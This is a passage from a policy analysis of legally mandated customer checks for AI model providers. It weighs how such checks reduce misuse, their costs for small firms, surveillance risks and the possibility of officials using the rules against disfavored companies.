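A legal minimum would make it harder for people who misuse models to switch to a provider with weaker checks. In the earlier example of two providers, a document check at one prevented abuse by 12 people, while checks at both prevented abuse by 96. Each provider would also have less reason to fear losing honest customers to its rival if it tightened its checks.

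A government minimum helps less if misusers can turn to foreign providers or open-weight models. Egan and Heim warn that a US scheme could push customers who value privacy toward countries with lighter rules, and they recommend working with other governments. A minimum therefore makes most sense for a few dangerous capabilities that only a handful of providers offer. Companies could keep setting their own checks for everything else.

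A law could also give users who are refused access a right to reasons and an appeal, and limit how long companies keep users' documents. It could name a public authority for companies to report serious misuse to, just as banks already have an authority to report to.

Governments need rules for their own decisions too. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) calls for a standard way to evaluate security risks and for remedies in proportion to them. In June, for instance, a published rule could have let officials require a better filter by a fixed date. The Center for American Progress would let the government restrict a model temporarily, but would require disclosures and access to the courts. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical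 facts".

### How could a legal minimum backfire?

Fear of fines could lead AI companies to refuse whole groups of customers, as it did with banks. But a law without penalties may achieve little. Egan and Heim note that American banks largely ignored their reporting duties until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985, after which reports rose sharply. Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to refuse whole groups by fining companies for failing to run reasonable checks, rather than for every customer who passes them and misuses a model. They could also penalize unjustified refusals.

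Compliance would cost small firms more per customer, which is probably also why tougher enforcement favored large banks. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* warned that the proposed cloud rule could impose substantial new burdens on technology companies and their foreign partners. Exempting every small firm would give people who want to misuse models an obvious place to go. A better exemption would depend on what the model can do, so that a homework app could skip the checks but a small company reselling a powerful hacking model could not.

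Mandatory checks could also help governments watch their citizens, because providers would have records linking people's names to their questions. A law could let officials see the records only with a court order, except in an emergency. This limit would offer little protection where the courts do what the government wants, and a later government could weaken it.

Officials could also use the rules against companies they dislike. The June order came while Anthropic was challenging in court the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. R Street traces that dispute to Anthropic's refusal to let the government use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar ones on models with comparable hacking abilities. Without published criteria,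 outsiders had little way to judge whether the order was a punishment.
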